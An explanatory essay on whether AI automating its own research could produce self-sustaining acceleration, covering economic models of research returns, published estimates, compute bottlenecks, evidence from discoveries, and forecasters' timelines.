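METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled. It could stay at the new pace for years or keep getting faster. The pace will level off if AI gives researchers a one-time boost, and will keep rising only if each improvement in the models speeds up research enough to bring the next one sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the second case self-sustaining acceleration, and requires that it continue even if the company adds no researchers or chips.

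Even if AI did every research task, progress could slow each year if improvements became harder to find faster than the AI got better at finding them. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "intelligence explosion" would instead follow, because an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.

### How one improvement affects the next

In the feedback loop, better models do more research, which produces better models. For example, if a model needs half as much computing power to run, a company can run twice as many copies on the same chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers once models reach expert level at today's running costs.

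Three things weaken the loop. Researchers make the easiest improvements first, and some of these, such as removing duplicate text from the training data, are changes a company can make only once. As more AI systems do research, they have to share the same chips. People also still do some of the steps, and their number doesn't grow when the models improve.

The simplest version of the standard economic model leaves out the last two problems. It assumes that AI does all the research, so doubling the quality of the software doubles the research workforce. The next doubling then takes less time than the last one only if it requires less than twice as much work.

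Economists measure this with the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If each doubling takes m times as much work as the one before, and twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work, then:

r = log 2 ÷ log m

When r is 1, progress continues at a steady rate. Above 1, each doubling comes faster than the last, and below 1, each takes longer. In the first of two examples with made-up numbers, each doubling takes 3 times as much work as the one before (r is about 0.6). In the second, it takes 1.6 times as much (r is about 1.5). Work is in months of the original workforce's time.

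| Doubling | AI workforce | Fading loop: work | Fading loop: months | Accelerating loop: work | Accelerating loop: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 2 | 18 | 9 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| Third | 4 | 54 | 13.5 | 15.4 | 3.8 |
| Fourth | 8 | 162 | 20.3 | 24.6 | 3.1 |
| Fifth | 16 | 486 | 30.4 | 39.3 | 2.5 |

Both loops make the software 32 times as good, but the first takes more than six and a half years and the second takes 20 months. Even the fading loop helps a great deal, because the fifth doubling alone would have taken 40 years instead of two and a half if the workforce had stayed at its original size.

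Taken literally, the accelerating loop would fit an unlimited number of doublings into 30 months. No real process can do that. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, so the practical question is how much AI improves before then.

### What past progress implies

Researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple in a year, r is 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists several published estimates alongside a new one:

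| What the estimate covers | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models, mainly the cost of training | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but nearly all the ranges include values both above and below it. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on extra chips. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including those would raise r.

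Chan and colleagues work out what the higher estimates would mean if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. On their averages, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling every four and a half months, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

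The averages behind that timetable imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. That is a generous assumption, because large teams usually duplicate some of each other's work. If r stays the same but doubling the number of researchers only doubles the speed of progress, the tenfold speedup takes nearly two years. If doubling the number makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, the speedup takes more than three and a half years.

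Tadepalli also objects that the standard model treats enough mediocre researchers as equal to one brilliant one. In Tadepalli's version, acceleration sustains itself only if AI takes over the remaining human tasks quickly enough that people don't hold up the work. AI must also become cheaper to run quickly enough, because otherwise the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

The return for each requirement must exceed 1. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for new tasks. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% probability, because the data are too poor to support one.

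The estimate for new tasks is probably too optimistic. It assumes that a model able to do tasks of a certain length can do every shorter one, and that research tasks vary in length like 96 tasks from METR's tests. But choosing an experiment may take a researcher ten minutes and still be harder for Claude than a day of programming. If Claude's judgement improves more slowly than the length of tasks it can handle, the steps that people still do will slow research for longer than Tadepalli's calculation implies.

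### How strong the loop is now

In a July METR note, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) summarised their paper of the same name, written with seven other economists. They ask whether the feedback from models to research is strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any such feedback, while others mean fully autonomous or explosive growth.

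Cunningham and colleagues' test multiplies three quantities:

- how much software efficiency improves when research effort grows
- how much more capable models become when efficiency improves
- how much research effort grows when models become more capable

If the product is more than 1, the acceleration sustains itself. They set the first quantity at 1 because efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. For the second, they assume that better software helps as much as extra training compute, so the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise by about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows 2.7-fold.

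Nobody has measured the third quantity well, so they calculated how large it would have to be. Each extra point on the index would have to increase research effort by about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5). For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To see how close that is, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released alongside Claude Code in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no help and Opus 4.8 gave the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026, each point would have added about 9%. They think fourfold is very likely too high. A researcher uplift of 1.5 to 2.5 best fits the spring evidence, and would mean only about 3% to 6% per point.

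The 15% threshold is uncertain too. If the first quantity were 1.89, the highest estimate of r in the table, the threshold would fall to about 8%. The staff's fourfold figure would then pass it, but the lower uplift would still fall short.

An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. Suppose uplift doubled from 2 to 4 between the spring and October, while Anthropic's own index rose about 15 points. Uplift would have grown roughly 5% per point, still well below the threshold. This is only a rough check because the two indexes aren't identical, but it suggests that a large recent speedup could have happened without a self-sustaining loop.

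Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough but seems to be strengthening. They also describe ways an acceleration could start but not last. For example, if two parts of a training program cost the same and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost roughly halves, but further work on that part saves almost nothing more.

The test leaves out a slower feedback loop through revenue. Better models bring in money that a company can spend on chips and data to improve the next models. Anthropic could therefore keep accelerating for a while even if software improvements alone couldn't sustain the acceleration.

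Whitfill and Cunningham don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and say they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

### Whether limited compute stops the loop

The argument over compute is about whether more or better researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. A careful researcher can design one experiment that answers a question three careless experiments would leave open. But some ideas need a large experiment to test them, however much researchers think about them first.

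Sceptics point to other industries, where labour and equipment are usually poor substitutes. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay from the research group Forethought, quotes Epoch AI's argument that any such acceleration would last only until compute became the bottleneck. Epoch AI cites an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If that figure held for AI research, and labour and compute started out equally important, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would make research only about five times as fast on the same chips. Manufacturing is weak evidence about AI research, though, and Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity in AI research itself.

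In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how readily research labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They analysed the data in two ways and got opposite answers. In one, labour could readily replace compute. In the other, which assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest models, each was nearly useless without the other.

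The disagreement is therefore largely about how big a useful experiment has to be. Suppose it always needs a hundredth of the compute of a full training run. Better software reduces the compute a given experiment needs, but it also lets the company train a more powerful model on the same chips, and the next experiments have to grow to match that model. The company therefore can't run more experiments than before on those chips. But if small experiments predict large results well enough, every gain in efficiency lets the company run more of them.

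There is evidence both for and against AI research continuing to accelerate itself. Researchers already use small models to predict how well large ones will perform, and better research might improve those predictions. But Epoch AI thinks innovations that help most at large scale, such as the Transformer, create a compute bottleneck that earlier analyses ignored. It also thinks some of those analyses underestimated how fast software was improving, which makes self-sustaining acceleration more likely.

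Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found so many methods that work best at large scale because compute kept growing, which made those methods the ones worth finding. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that make better use of small training runs. That seems plausible, but nobody can know in advance how many such methods exist.

Today's agents also seem to run out of good ideas quickly. METR measured how much extra spending improved agents' results in a public contest to train a small language model faster. Human work cost roughly $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. Agents found their first gains more cheaply, but improved little after a few thousand dollars per run. More copies of the same model wouldn't have helped much, though a better model might have.

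A large AI workforce also has to divide up the work. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that no number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to make changes, test them and make further changes. AI research has similar sequences, and a large training run can take three months or more. If methods for coordinating researchers improve as fast as their numbers grow, the standard model still holds. If they improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer or turns into ordinary steady growth. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied which is more likely.

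### Discoveries outside the laboratories

If AI were making all kinds of research much faster, some of the effect should be publicly visible. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for this effect in METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* by comparing the rate of discoveries before and after January.

In cybersecurity, they found a sharp rise in disclosed flaws. The developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 security flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026. AI had clearly found at least 18 of the 39. Disclosures for the Firefox browser rose from 210 in 2025 to 342 by early August 2026. The practical effect was smaller than these counts suggest. Across all software, reported flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026, while the number attackers were known to have used rose only 10%.

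Mathematics had probably sped up as well, but the evidence was weaker. Monthly papers in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July, and AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists. But more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found no increase in the number of results per paper and no fall in the rate of errors in theorems.

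Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in algorithms, the kind of discovery closest to AI research. They followed seven long-running efforts, including the contest to train a small language model. AI had contributed five improvements to that contest and set a record in an image-recognition contest, but progress had not clearly sped up in either. The chess program Stockfish kept improving at its usual rate, with almost no credited help from language models.

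This counts somewhat against a powerful feedback loop, because coding agents ought to be good at problems with a clear score. But AI companies keep their most valuable improvements secret, and people have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws than on using it for these problems. Some of the seven series also have too few data points to show a recent change.

Several major results came after the study. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, which greatly strengthens the evidence for mathematics. In October, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI published AI-generated methods for computing the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, in slightly fewer steps than the standard method. The August finding on algorithms may therefore be out of date, but fewer steps don't always make a program faster, and this result doesn't show that training AI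 has become cheaper.

### What forecasters expect

Jack Clark forecast a better than 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he imagined telling a system to "make a better version of yourself" and having it do so without help. He also expected progress to speed up, but his forecast is about automation and doesn't depend on faster progress. The system could build a successor that was only slightly better, and the one after that might take longer.

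The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the added speed was doubling every five months, and that full automation would come at 20 times the original speed. On those estimates, the added speed would take about 21 months to grow from 1 to 19 times the original speed, which puts full automation in spring 2028.

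One of Kokotajlo's colleagues estimated a 60% chance of reaching this milestone by January 2030. The group also changed its model to include the time needed to retrain AI systems with each new method, which made very rapid acceleration after the milestone less likely. METR's *Notes* list Thomas Kwa's simpler model from February, which predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032.

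Forecasters were more cautious about the pace itself. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (Cunningham et al., 2025), experts gave a median 20% chance of a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute before 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, gave a median of 8%. Both groups answered in August 2025, before most of the recent rise in AI-written code, so they might give higher numbers now.

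The philosopher David Thorstad is sceptical of an intelligence explosion in general. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, he argues that good ideas become harder to find, that one hard-to-speed-up component can slow the rest, and that resources and physics impose limits. These are good reasons to expect an acceleration to end, but they don't show whether it would end after a twofold speedup or a hundredfold one.

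Optimists and sceptics about the loop disagree most about whether more AI researchers can keep speeding up progress when the number of chips stays the same. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates a future in which AI does the research, its effective workforce grows in proportion to software quality, and compute for experiments stays fixed. Progress in the simulation can accelerate only if the growing workforce makes up for the fixed compute, which sceptics doubt it can do for long.

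Ho and Whitfill (2025) call for direct tests of this in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI company could randomly give its teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress, perhaps using AI agents for the labour to save money. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
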